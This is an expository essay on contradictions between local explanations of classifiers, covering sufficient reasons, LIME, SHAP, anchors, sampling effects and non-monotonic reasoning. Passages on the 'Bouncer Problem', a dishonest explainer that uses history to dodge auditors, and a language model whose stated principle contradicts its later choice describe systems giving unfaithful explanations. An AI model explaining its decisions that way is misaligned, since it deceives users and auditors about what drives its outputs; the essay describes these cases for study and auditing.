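# Contradictions between local explanations, and non-monotonic reasoning as a way to resolve them

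## What a local explanation says, and how two can contradict each other

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave a certain output for one input. People want such accounts because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a large neural network. Two explanations that each look reasonable alone can imply opposite things about a third case, but much of the research treats each explanation in isolation. One proposal for dealing with these contradictions comes from the study of non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

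Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, give an example from lending. A model accepts one applicant "because age is at most 45" and rejects another "because salary is at most 50K". Both reasons seem plausible, but they imply opposite decisions for a 30-year-old who earns 40K. The model will give this applicant only one answer, so at least one of the reasons is wrong.

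### The basic terms

The lending model is a classifier, a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "accept" and "reject". Age and salary are features. An instance is one input, with a value for each feature, and the feature space is the set of all possible instances. Even twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 instances, so many explanation methods work from a sample, a limited set of instances together with the model's outputs for them.

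A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show the difference between global and local explanations with a decision tree, a model in which each branch is a series of questions about an instance that ends in a class. A reader can understand a small tree as a whole, so the tree is a global explanation of its outputs. In a large tree, the reader can still follow the branch that applies to one instance, and the questions along that branch form a local explanation.

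The loan reasons are meant as sufficient reasons, also called abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that are enough for the output. Let κ be the classifier, x the instance and E a set of some of x's feature values. Then E is a sufficient reason if κ(y) = κ(x) for every instance y in the feature space that has the values in E. Many authors also require that E contain nothing superfluous. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) defines a weaker version, in which the condition has to hold only for instances y in a sample. Reasons that meet this weaker condition often contradict one another.

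Sufficient reasons can also be global. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is a local sufficient reason for every possible input. If salary alone always determines the outcome, whatever an applicant earns, then salary is a global sufficient reason.

### What an explanation implies about other inputs

In *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) treat an explanation E as a commitment about how the model behaves. They write E ⊨ (x, y) when E implies that the model outputs y for input x. How much an explanation implies depends largely on its form.

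Among local explanations, rules imply the most about other instances, because a rule marks out a region of the feature space and anyone can check whether a new instance falls inside it. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels landscape photographs and explains the label "savannah" with the rule "contains a zebra". Any other picture with a zebra in it should then get the same label, even if its own explanation is about a baobab tree.

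Some rules, such as anchors, allow exceptions. An anchor's quality depends on the share of instances in its region that get the same output. Suppose two anchors point to opposite outputs and each holds for 95 per cent of its region. Every instance in the overlap is an exception to one of them, so the overlap can be no larger than 5 per cent of the first region plus 5 per cent of the second. Two anchors can contradict each other in a small overlap like this without either being faulty.

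Feature weights imply much less. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, assign a weight to each feature of one instance. SHAP's weights add up to the difference between the model's output for that instance and its average output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) points out that the weights describe only that instance, so they give no prediction for any other. Selbæk and Hammer had to add a step to get predictions from SHAP. For each feature, they averaged the weights from many explained instances over ranges of the feature's values to get a curve, then summed the curves at the new instance. Averaging the total weights of nearby instances would be simpler, but it fails because the individual weights cancel out, so an invented set of weights with the same totals would give the same predictions.

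LIME works slightly differently. It fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the instance. The surrogate is usually a linear formula, which gives a value for any input, so two LIME explanations can predict different outputs for an applicant who lies between the two applicants they explain. That is hard to call a contradiction, though, because the region where each formula is accurate is sometimes unstated, as Dasgupta and colleagues observe.

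When an explanation is free text, readers have to work out its scope themselves. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe a language model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. To measure such expectations, they asked annotators whether an explanation logically entails an answer to a new question, and let them fill gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

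Other cases are less clear. In one, a model compares average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this explanation implied something about turtles and sharks because it reveals a method, while others thought it did not because it mentions neither animal. Annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was about 0.50 on factual questions and 0.27 on a task of picking the better of two replies. So people will sometimes disagree about whether two free-text explanations contradict each other.

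Consistency across instances means that explanations of different instances never imply different outputs for the same input. In Paulino-Passos and Toni's notation, explanations E₁, …, Eₙ are consistent if there are no input x and outputs y ≠ y′ such that E₁, …, Eₙ ⊨ (x, y) and E₁, …, Eₙ ⊨ (x, y′).

For sufficient reasons, the property has a more precise form called coherence, which requires that reasons for different classes never fit the same possible instance. Two reasons meet this requirement only if they specify incompatible values for at least one feature they share. The loan reasons share no feature, so the same applicant could fit both. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier also list two simpler failures. The same reason may appear for both outcomes, or one reason may contain the other, as when "salary at most 50K" explains a rejection and "salary at most 50K and age at most 45" explains an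 acceptance.

A single explanation and one later output can be enough to produce a contradiction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Any explanation of the second answer has to imply swerving, but the first explanation implies going straight in that case too.

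Researchers use these words differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "consistency" for identical inputs getting identical explanations, and "coherence" for agreement with what people already believe. Dasgupta and colleagues call a system consistent when instances with the same explanation get the same output. The two loan applicants don't violate this definition, because their explanations differ.

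### Instability, disagreement and unfaithfulness

Explanations can vary even when the input stays the same. LIME draws its variations of the input at random, so a second run on the same loan application fits a slightly different surrogate and may rank the features in another order. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of this instability and tested them on credit-risk data. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several methods 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets. They measured how many of the top-ranked features had weights that overlapped little enough across runs for their order to be meaningful. SHAP generally ranked more features meaningfully than LIME did, and on two datasets its weights hardly changed between runs.

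Instability is a nuisance of a different kind from the loan contradiction. Fixing the random seed makes the variation disappear from view, and drawing more samples tends to reduce it. Neither would help the 30-year-old, because both loan reasons could come out word for word the same on every run. (Some authors also use "stability" for similar inputs getting similar explanations, which is another matter again.)

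Two methods may also disagree about one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of feature-weight methods, cites an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Often the methods compute different quantities. For example, a lending model might use only salary, in a town where older people earn more. Age should then get a weight of zero if the method measures how the output changes when someone else's age replaces the applicant's, but some weight if it measures what the applicant's age reveals about the likely output. Both answers are right, and neither implies a false output for anybody.

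A single explanation can be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determines the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) judges the explanations language models write about themselves to be highly plausible but questionably faithful.

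An unfaithful explanation need not contradict anything its reader can see. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames, say, their shoes. The service can automate this by first making its discriminatory decision, then building a second classifier that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same output for this one customer, and explaining that classifier instead. The customer can check that the reason applies to them and fits the outcome, and will find nothing wrong. Exposing the service requires making several queries and comparing the answers, and Le Merrer and Trédan found that even then the chance of catching it is low in practical settings.

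A contradiction proves that some explanation is wrong, but explanations that don't contradict each other can still all be false. For example, a staircase light has a switch at the top and a switch at the bottom, and it is on exactly when the two are in different positions. Someone observes, with the bottom switch down, that the light is off when the top switch is down and on when the top switch is up. This sample of two observations supports two explanations, "off because the top switch is down" and "on because the top switch is up". They are coherent, because no position of the switches fits both, and they match everything in the sample. Yet both are false, because each predicts the wrong result when the bottom switch is up. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui use a classifier with this pattern of outputs to show that a reason can hold on a sample and fail on the feature space.

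*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a language model's explanations to be faithful. A model might produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal processes that happen to agree. A contradiction between two explanations also doesn't always show that one is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. The two explanations may therefore be about different answers.

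### The penguin, and three uses of "monotonic"

In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Everyday reasoning is often non-monotonic, meaning that new information can cancel a conclusion without refuting the beliefs that led to it. For example, someone hears that Pip is a bird and concludes that Pip can fly, then takes the conclusion back on learning that Pip is a penguin. They still believe that Pip is a bird and that birds fly.

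If the eagle explanation, "all birds can fly", is a strict universal claim, a "no" for penguins contradicts it. If it means that birds normally fly, penguins are an exception and the explanation still holds. Paulino-Passos and Toni favour the second kind of reading, on which a later explanation may override an earlier one, and they cite psychological evidence that people do not reason monotonically with conditional statements. However, a reader who allows for exceptions cannot be sure what the explanation implies about the next bird.

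The word "monotonic" also describes explainers and classifiers. An explainer is monotonic if all its explanations stay valid when the sample grows. An explainer that gave the staircase reasons would not be monotonic. If the sample gained an observation in which the top switch is down, the bottom switch is up and the light is on, "off because the top switch is down" would no longer hold.

The word "monotonic" has a different meaning for classifiers. A monotonic classifier's output never falls as a feature rises. A lending model that accepts everyone who earns more than 50K and rejects everyone else is monotonic in salary, since a pay rise never turns an acceptance into a rejection. It can still produce the contradiction in the loan example. Suppose a sample contains two applicants, a 35-year-old on 80K whom the model accepts and a 60-year-old on 40K whom it rejects. "Age at most 45" fits only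 the accepted applicant and "salary at most 50K" only the rejected one, so on this sample they count as sufficient reasons for acceptance and rejection respectively. The 30-year-old on 40K again fits both. The model would reject this customer, so the reason about age is false.

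## Why explanations built from a sample conflict

An explainer that tested "age at most 45" on every possible applicant, rather than just a sample of two, would have rejected it because of the 30-year-old earning 40K. Sufficient reasons that pass this full test never conflict.

For the proof, let E be a sufficient reason for class c and E′ a sufficient reason for a different class c′. Suppose no feature has one value in E and another in E′. Then we can build an instance z that has all the values in both, filling in the remaining features in any way. Since z has the values in E, κ(z) = c. Since it also has the values in E′, κ(z) = c′. But a classifier gives each instance only one class, so at least one feature must have different values in E and E′.

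In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud (2021) calls reasons that hold on the whole feature space "absolute" and reasons that hold on a sample "plausible". For the staircase light, every absolute reason includes the positions of both switches, as in "off because both switches are down".

### The cost of checking every instance

To check a reason fully, an explainer has to hold the reason's values fixed and test every combination of the other features' values. With twenty yes-or-no features, a reason that fixes three of them leaves 2¹⁷ = 131,072 instances to test. With a hundred features, it leaves 2⁹⁷, far too many for any computer to test.

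Testing whether a reason is sufficient is hard even when the model's formula is known. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, cite the result that this test is co-NP-complete. A single exception quickly proves that a reason is not sufficient, but no known method can always show quickly that there are no exceptions, and none exists unless P equals NP. Testing is even harder for a black box, which outsiders can query but not inspect. Cooper and Amgoud point out that the only option is then to search the whole feature space, since any untested instance could be an exception.

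Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, show that the check is fast for some models, including linear and monotonic classifiers. If a lending model is monotonic in every feature, an explainer can test a reason for acceptance on a single applicant whose other features all have their lowest values. If the model accepts that applicant, it accepts everyone else who fits the reason.

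How hard a reason is to check can also depend on which decision it explains. Suppose a bank has a list of profiles, each a combination of yes-or-no features, and accepts anyone who matches at least one. A reason for rejection is easy to check because it only has to rule out each profile, while a reason for acceptance is hard to check because the applicants who fit it may qualify through different profiles.

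Software can sometimes search for exceptions without trying every instance. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated the trees into logical constraints and used a solver to look for an instance that fits the reason but that the model assigns to another class. Run times were generally comparable to those of LIME and Anchors, which produces the anchors described earlier. However, the approach needs access to the model's internals in a form a solver can handle.

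Sampling avoids all this by checking a reason only against the instances in the sample. With m instances and n features, this takes at most about mn comparisons, or 200,000 for 10,000 instances with twenty features. It also works on a black box.

But the proof no longer applies. The instance z that fits both reasons exists in the feature space but may be missing from the sample, so the explainer may not have tested either reason on it. A sample also contains fewer exceptions, so an explainer that searches for short reasons can drop more feature values before it finds one. Amgoud and colleagues proved that every reason that holds on the whole feature space contains a reason that holds on the sample, and the reason from the sample is often shorter. Shorter reasons fit more instances, so they are more likely to overlap.

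### Seven people and a hike

An example from Amgoud's talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (2021) shows how this happens. A model uses four yes-or-no features to predict whether someone will go hiking, and the sample has seven people.

| Person | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
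| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

In this sample, nobody without a vacation hikes, so "no vacation" is a sufficient reason for not hiking. Everyone without a meeting hikes, so "no meeting" is a sufficient reason for hiking. The two reasons conflict for a person who has neither a vacation nor a meeting, but the table includes no such person, since everyone in it has exactly one of the two.

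The sample supports three more reasons that contain no unnecessary conditions: "vacation, so hike", "meeting, so no hike", and "concert and no exhibition, so no hike". The last rests on person 5 alone. All five reasons match the model on the people in the sample, but each conflicts with at least one other. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen different people, nine of whom are missing from the table. For each of those nine, some reasons imply a hike and others imply no hike.

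Amgoud then adds an eighth person, who has a vacation and a concert but no meeting or exhibition, and who hikes. The reason "concert and no exhibition, so no hike" still fits the first seven people, but it is no longer sufficient on the larger sample. An explainer that gives such reasons is therefore not monotonic. Person 5 still has two explanations, "no vacation" and "meeting".

Only someone with neither a vacation nor a meeting could settle the clash between "no vacation" and "no meeting", and the eighth person also has exactly one of the two. If someone with neither hiked, "no vacation, so no hike" would be false, and if they didn't, "no meeting, so hike" would be false. Without such a person, an explainer needs another way to choose, and Amgoud proposes one from argumentation theory, the formal study of how arguments defeat each other.

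### Sampling around one instance

LIME and Anchors generate instances for each explanation instead of using one fixed table for all of them, so two explanations of the same model can be based on different evidence.

LIME makes its random variations by switching parts of the instance on and off, for example by deleting words from a text. When it fits its linear formula, it gives more influence to variations close to the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets this influence to exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. A variation at distance σ counts about 37 per cent as much as one right beside the original, and one at twice that distance counts less than 2 per cent as much. Doubling σ raises the farther variation's influence to about 37 per cent, so variations that hardly mattered before now help to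 determine the weights.

Anchors builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it keeps the values named in the rule, varies the rest, and estimates how often the model's output stays the same. It stops when this share very probably meets a threshold, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) set at 95 per cent in *Anchors*. For tables, they filled in the rest of an instance from rows of a dataset, and for text, they replaced the other words with similar words that were the same part of speech.

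This way of sampling can hide an overlap between anchors. In one of their examples, a model that judges film reviews calls one sentence positive because it contains "not" and "bad", and another negative because it contains "not" and "good". A review that says "not good, in fact bad" fits both anchors. But when the explainer varies "This movie is not bad", it keeps "not" and "bad" and replaces the other words, so "good" hardly ever appears. The limit on how far two 95 per cent anchors can overlap doesn't apply here, because each percentage refers to variations of a different sentence.

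The size of the neighbourhood, the region around the instance from which the explainer samples, can change the rule. Suppose a bank accepts applicants under 60 who earn more than 50K, and applicants of 60 or over who earn more than 80K. It accepts a 57-year-old on 70K and rejects a 62-year-old on the same salary. If the explainer samples only people within two years of each applicant's age, age makes no difference to the decisions in either sample. The explainer then gives "salary above 50K" as the rule for the acceptance and "salary at most 80K" as the rule for the rejection, and these rules conflict for everyone who earns between 50K and 80K. If it samples people within ten years, both samples include people on either side of 60, so the rules must include age. They become "salary above 50K and age under 60" and "salary at most 80K and age 60 or over", which cannot conflict.

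Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, argue that a neighbourhood's size, shape and sampling method all affect the rule, and that several choices may be equally plausible. They also argue that readers go wrong because the explainer doesn't print the neighbourhood. The narrow rule above is true of people aged 55 to 59, but without that condition it looks as if it applies to everyone. Printing the neighbourhood would help, though they note that people can rarely take in one with many dimensions.

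Explanations built from separate neighbourhoods can even give the same reason for opposite outcomes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, imagine two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank approves one and turns down the other, and tells both that the reason is an age of 30 to 45 and an income of 50K to 70K. This could not have happened if the bank had checked both explanations strictly against one sample that included both friends, because each friend would have been an exception to the other's explanation.

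Ignatiev and colleagues tested how often anchors fail outside their neighbourhoods. In one example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins (the dataset lists the pit viper as toothless). The same four conditions fit a toad, which the model classifies as an amphibian. A reason that holds on the whole feature space needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

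On two of the five datasets, more than 99 per cent of the anchors had at least one exception somewhere in the feature space, and on two others more than 80 per cent did. This test is severe because an anchor is allowed some exceptions, but here a single one counted as a failure. The exception could even be an animal that cannot exist, although the toad was in the original dataset.

### Slopes that point in opposite directions

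Feature weights can seem to conflict even when the sampling is perfect. For example, the function f(x) = x² has slope −2 at x = −1, where a small increase in x lowers the output, and slope +2 at x = 1, where a small increase raises it. A local explanation that reports these slopes as weights is correct at both points.

The conflict appears when a reader extends the local explanations. The tangent to the curve at x = −1 is −2x − 1, and the tangent at x = 1 is 2x − 1. At x = 1, the first line gives −3, while the second gives the true value, 1. At x = 0, both lines give −1, but the true value is 0.

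Similarly, in the film reviews, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another. Ribeiro and colleagues saw nothing wrong with either explanation in its own neighbourhood, but warned that someone who had read only the first might expect "not" to make other reviews positive too. They designed anchors partly to solve this problem, since an anchor is a rule that at least makes clear which instances it covers.

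### How often reasons from a sample conflict

Amgoud and colleagues measured conflict on five datasets with feature spaces small enough to list in full. They took a random share of all possible instances as the sample and computed every sufficient reason that the sample supported and that contained nothing superfluous. The table gives the percentage of these reasons that conflicted with no other.

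| Share of feature space sampled | Income | Diabetes | Loans | Titanic survival | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 3.48 | 0.04 |
| 75% | 7.78 | 13.18 | 13.76 | 16.39 | 2.84 |
| 93.75% | 50.48 | 60.36 | 66.66 | 50.74 | 38.96 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With half the feature space in the sample, between 0.04 and 3.48 per cent of the reasons were free of conflict. Even when only one possible instance in sixteen was missing, the figure was between 39 and 67 per cent. The last row has to be 100 per cent, by the proof above. Real samples usually cover far less of the feature space than any of these. With twenty yes-or-no features, 10,000 instances cover less than 1 per cent of it.

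Amgoud and colleagues treat the reasons without conflicts as the correct ones, but a reason without conflicts can still be false. By this standard, both false reasons about the staircase light would count as correct. A false reason goes undetected whenever the sample supports no overlapping reason for another class.

A true reason can also be in conflict. Suppose the hiking model's output depends only on whether someone has a vacation. Then "vacation, so hike" and "no vacation, so no hike" are both true, but each conflicts with a false reason. The hiking sample would score zero on the measure, although two of its five reasons are true. Because one false reason can conflict with many true ones, the percentages in the table don't measure accuracy. They show that if an explainer reports everything its sample supports, almost every reason it gives will conflict with another, unless the sample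 is nearly complete.

### Conflicts over impossible inputs

In the experiment, every combination of feature values had the same chance of entering the sample. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations never occur in reality. For example, nobody is both 20 years old and 30 years into a career. If two reasons conflict only for people who cannot exist, the conflict seems harmless.

The objection has some force in the hiking example. Suppose people have a meeting on every working day and never on vacation. Then "no vacation" and "no meeting" never fit the same person. Only eight of the sixteen combinations are possible, and Amgoud's eight people are exactly those eight. The four reasons that remain after the eighth person joins are then all true and do not conflict. But the table alone cannot establish this rule. The same rows would appear if people with neither a vacation nor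 a meeting existed but were missing from the sample, and then at least one of the reasons would be false.

Cooper and Amgoud build such constraints into the definitions, so a sufficient reason has to hold only for the instances that the constraints allow, and two reasons conflict only if both fit an allowed instance. Reasons checked against every allowed instance are still coherent, by the same proof. But all five kinds of sample-based reason they compared can conflict, even though this definition of conflict ignores impossible inputs.

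Their example is a model that decides whether an animal is a mammal. It classifies a mouse as a mammal because it "milks its young", and an eagle as a non-mammal because it "lays eggs". Both reasons can hold on a sample of ordinary animals, but they conflict on a platypus, which does both. The platypus is a real animal, but rare enough that a sample could easily lack one.

Constraints also create complications. Cooper and Marques-Silva describe a medicine that doctors may give to anyone with flu except pregnant women. Bob, a man with flu, receives it. If an explainer uses the constraint that men cannot be pregnant, "he is a man and has flu" becomes a sufficient reason, although the prescribing rule does not refer to gender. Cooper and Amgoud would discard this reason because another one, "not pregnant and has flu", covers all the same people and others too. Comparing the coverage of reasons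 makes the full check even harder, and someone has to know the constraints.

Another reply to the objection is to count conflicts only where there are data. Bobek and Mozolewski did this on six standard datasets with LUX, an explainer that Bobek helped to develop. LUX fits a small decision tree to the neighbourhood of each instance. Two rules counted as contradictory if they predicted different classes and both covered some of the same nearby records. Bobek and Mozolewski gave each rule a score between 0, for no contradictions, and 1, depending on how many neighbouring rules contradicted it and how much they overlapped.

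The average scores ranged from 0.007 on breast cancer data to 0.057 on sonar data. These are low, but none was zero, so every dataset contained records for which two of the printed rules implied different classes. The scores don't translate into a share of rules, because the formula combines the number of contradictions with their size.

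## Treating explanations as commitments that later ones can override

A user who asks a system to explain its outputs for one instance after another will eventually get two explanations that conflict. Paulino-Passos and Toni leave the explanations unchanged and change how the user combines them. They treat each explanation as a provisional commitment to certain outputs, which a later explanation can override.

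### Queries, histories and commitments

In their model, a system consists of a classifier C and an explainer, and the user cannot look inside either. The user submits an input x, the classifier returns an output y = C(x), and the explainer returns an explanation of that pair. The user can then stop or submit another input. The history is the list of input-output pairs so far.

The classifier ignores the history, so an input gets the same output whenever the user asks about it. The explainer can use the history. Formally, it is a function that takes a history (x₀, y₀), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and returns a sequence of explanations E₀, …, Eₙ, one for each pair. An honest explainer can use the history to improve on its earlier explanations. A dishonest one can also use it to avoid contradictions, which can alert an auditor to the dishonesty.

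Treating the explainer as a function means that the same history always produces the same explanations, so the history doesn't need to store them. LIME fits this description only with a fixed random seed. For methods that vary between runs, Paulino-Passos and Toni would add past explanations to the history.

Because the explainer returns the whole sequence after every query, it could replace an explanation that the user has already seen. An interaction-stable explainer never changes the explanation it gives for a pair, however long the history grows. Any explainer that looks at each pair separately is interaction-stable, but one that computes sufficient reasons from the history may not be. If such an explainer had told person 5 in the hiking example that they would not hike because of "concert and no exhibition", it would have to replace that reason once the eighth person joined the history.

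Interaction-stability keeps the explanations fixed, but what they imply together can still change. Paulino-Passos and Toni write (E₀, …, Eₙ) ⊨ (x, y) to mean that a sequence of explanations implies (x, y), and the order of the explanations can matter. They deliberately leave open how to work out this implication, because it depends on the kind of explanation and on how a user would read it. If the explanations are sufficient reasons, the user can check which ones fit x. Another option is to merge the local explanations into one global explanation and look up x there.

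They derive two further relations from this one. In the first, a history H entails a pair, written H ⊢ (x, y), if the explainer's explanations for H commit the system to y for x, so someone who has seen the whole exchange should expect y for x. In the second, a sequence of explanations entails a single explanation E, written (E₀, …, Eₙ) ⊢ₑ E, if the sequence already makes every commitment that E makes, so the user would learn nothing new from E.

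These relations matter because the usual properties of non-monotonic reasoning describe what happens when we add a conclusion to the premises, which is possible only if both are the same kind of thing. With ⊨, the premises are explanations and the conclusions are input-output pairs, but with ⊢ both are input-output pairs, and with ⊢ₑ both are explanations.

Paulino-Passos and Toni call the relation ⊨ consistent if no sequence of explanations implies two outputs for one input, and ⊢ consistent if no history entails two outputs for one input. Consistency therefore depends on how the user reads the explanations as well as on what they contain, so the same two rules can contradict each other on one reading but not on another.

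### A clash that specificity resolves

In their first example, an input is a pair of numbers (f, g), the output is 0 or 1, and an explanation is a set of if-then rules. The user asks about (5, 0) and gets the output 1, "because f > 0". The user then tries (20, 5). The same rule applies, so they expect 1 again, but the output is 0, "because f > 10 and g > 3".

On a naive reading, the user applies every rule that fits. Both rules fit (20, 5), so the explanations commit the system to both 1 and 0, which is a contradiction.

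The alternative is specificity, by which a rule for a narrower set of cases overrides a broader one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that "penguins usually don't fly" overrides "birds usually fly" because penguins are one kind of bird. The two rules about f and g are related in the same way, since every input with f > 10 and g > 3 also has f > 0, while (5, 0) fits only the broader rule. The contradiction disappears if only the most specific rule that fits an input applies to it.

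| Input | Implied by the first rule alone | Both rules, naive reading | Both rules, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 5) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

In the notation, (E₀) ⊨ ((20, 5), 1), but (E₀, E₁) ⊨ ((20, 5), 0), and the earlier commitment to 1 is gone. A new explanation has cancelled a consequence of an old one, so this way of reading explanations is non-monotonic. (The published paper swaps the labels 0 and 1 partway through this example and the next.)

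The drawback of this flexibility is that the user had a false expectation about (20, 5) between the two queries and still cannot tell whether (20, 0) is another exception.

### What a confirmed expectation should leave alone

If any new piece of information could cancel any conclusion, nobody could rely on non-monotonic reasoning, so logicians have looked for weaker guarantees to replace monotonicity. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out several in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), and Paulino-Passos and Toni adapt three of them to explanations. Below, H is a history, p and q are input-output pairs, and H + p is H with p added at the end.

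Reflexivity requires that H ⊢ p for every pair p in H. This means that users must still be able to derive every output they have received from the explanations they have been given. Paulino-Passos and Toni regard it as a failure of explanation if users cannot do this.

They don't expect reflexivity to hold for ⊢ₑ, because a sequence no longer entails an explanation that a later one overrides. In the example, E₀ alone implies 1 for (20, 5), but the sequence (E₀, E₁) implies 0, so the sequence doesn't entail E₀.

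Cautious monotonicity requires that if H ⊢ p and H ⊢ q, then H + p ⊢ q. If a user expects certain outputs for two inputs, asks about one, and gets the output they expected, they should keep their expectation for the other. Users can drop an expectation only after seeing an output they did not expect.

Cut works in the opposite direction. If H ⊢ p and H + p ⊢ q, then H ⊢ q. An answer the user already expected should not create new expectations.

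Kraus and colleagues argue for both principles using the example of a racehorse called Fireball. Suppose someone expects rain tonight and also expects Fireball to win tomorrow. Cautious monotonicity requires them to still expect Fireball to win once it has rained. If instead they expect rain, and expect Fireball to win if it rains, cut requires them to already expect Fireball to win. Together, the two principles mean that learning something expected does not change what else a person expects, so people don't have to revise their beliefs each time an expectation is confirmed.

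Both principles can fail when "expected" means "more likely than some threshold". Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent. Rain and a win for Fireball each have a probability of 82 per cent, so both count as expected. But Fireball loses only when it rains, so the chance of a win given rain is 64/82, or about 78 per cent. Once it rains, the win no longer counts as expected. Rules that hold for a stated share of cases, such as anchors, can behave in the same way.

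Paulino-Passos and Toni's second example shows cautious monotonicity failing for explanations. The user again asks about (5, 0) and gets 1, "because f > 0", which leads them to expect 1 for both (20, 5) and (20, −10). They ask about (20, 5) and get 1, as expected, but the explanation now contains two rules: "if f > 10 and g ≤ 0, then 0" and "if f > 10 and g > 0, then 1". Both are more specific than the original rule, and the first fits (20, −10). The user must now expect 0 there instead of 1, even though they predicted the output for (20, 5) correctly.

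The new expectation about (20, −10) may well be correct, in which case the user is better off. The failure is in how they reached it. A user who finds that a prediction was right would normally take this as support for the rule behind it, but here the rule stopped applying to half of its region above f = 10 just then. Someone who looked only at the outputs, and skipped the explanation because the answer was unsurprising, would have missed the change.

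Paulino-Passos gives a more everyday version in the talk *Monotonicity, Noise-Tolerance, and Explanations in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*. A user asks an image classifier for pictures it is confident about. It is confident that one shows a cat and that another shows a tiger. The user confirms that the second shows a tiger, and the classifier is then no longer confident that the first shows a cat.

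The talk also describes how such a failure could make the order of questions matter. The failure concerns a classifier that decides cases by precedent and lets a more specific precedent override a less specific one. The counterexample uses letters for the facts of each case, but a dispute about bicycles has the same structure. Suppose a court holds people liable for taking a bicycle unless the owner consented, and for damaging one unless the damage was accidental. Ann took a bicycle with consent and damaged it, so she is liable for the damage. Ben also had consent but damaged the bicycle by accident, so he is not liable.

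If the court adds its ruling on Ann to the precedents before deciding Ben's case, Ben becomes liable for taking a bicycle with permission. Ann's case (taking, consent and damage) is more specific than the precedent about consent and has the opposite outcome, so it overrides that precedent. Nothing then blocks the rule that people who take bicycles are liable. Everybody expected the ruling on Ann, yet it reversed the decision on Ben. Whoever brings the two cases could pick the order that gives the result they want.

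In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2021), Paulino-Passos and Toni proved that this classifier lacks cautious monotonicity and built a variant that has it. The variant leaves out any precedent whose outcome the less specific ones already predict, so the ruling on Ann is never added to the list. The benefit, which they describe in terms of self-training, is that adding the variant's own conclusions to its data does not change the classifier. Paulino-Passos reports that the original and the variant gave the same results on 32 published US cases about trade secrets, so the flaw may be rare in practice.

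For a classifier that always gives an output, cautious monotonicity and cut either both hold or both fail. If a confirmed prediction changes another prediction from 1 to 0, an old expectation disappears and a new one appears, so both principles fail. Explanations are different because they often imply nothing about an input. Suppose the user has the rule "f > 0, so 1", asks about (20, 5), gets the expected 1, and receives the explanation "because g > 3". They now also expect 1 for (−5, 5), about which they had no expectation before. This violates cut but not cautious monotonicity, because the user has gained an expectation without losing any.

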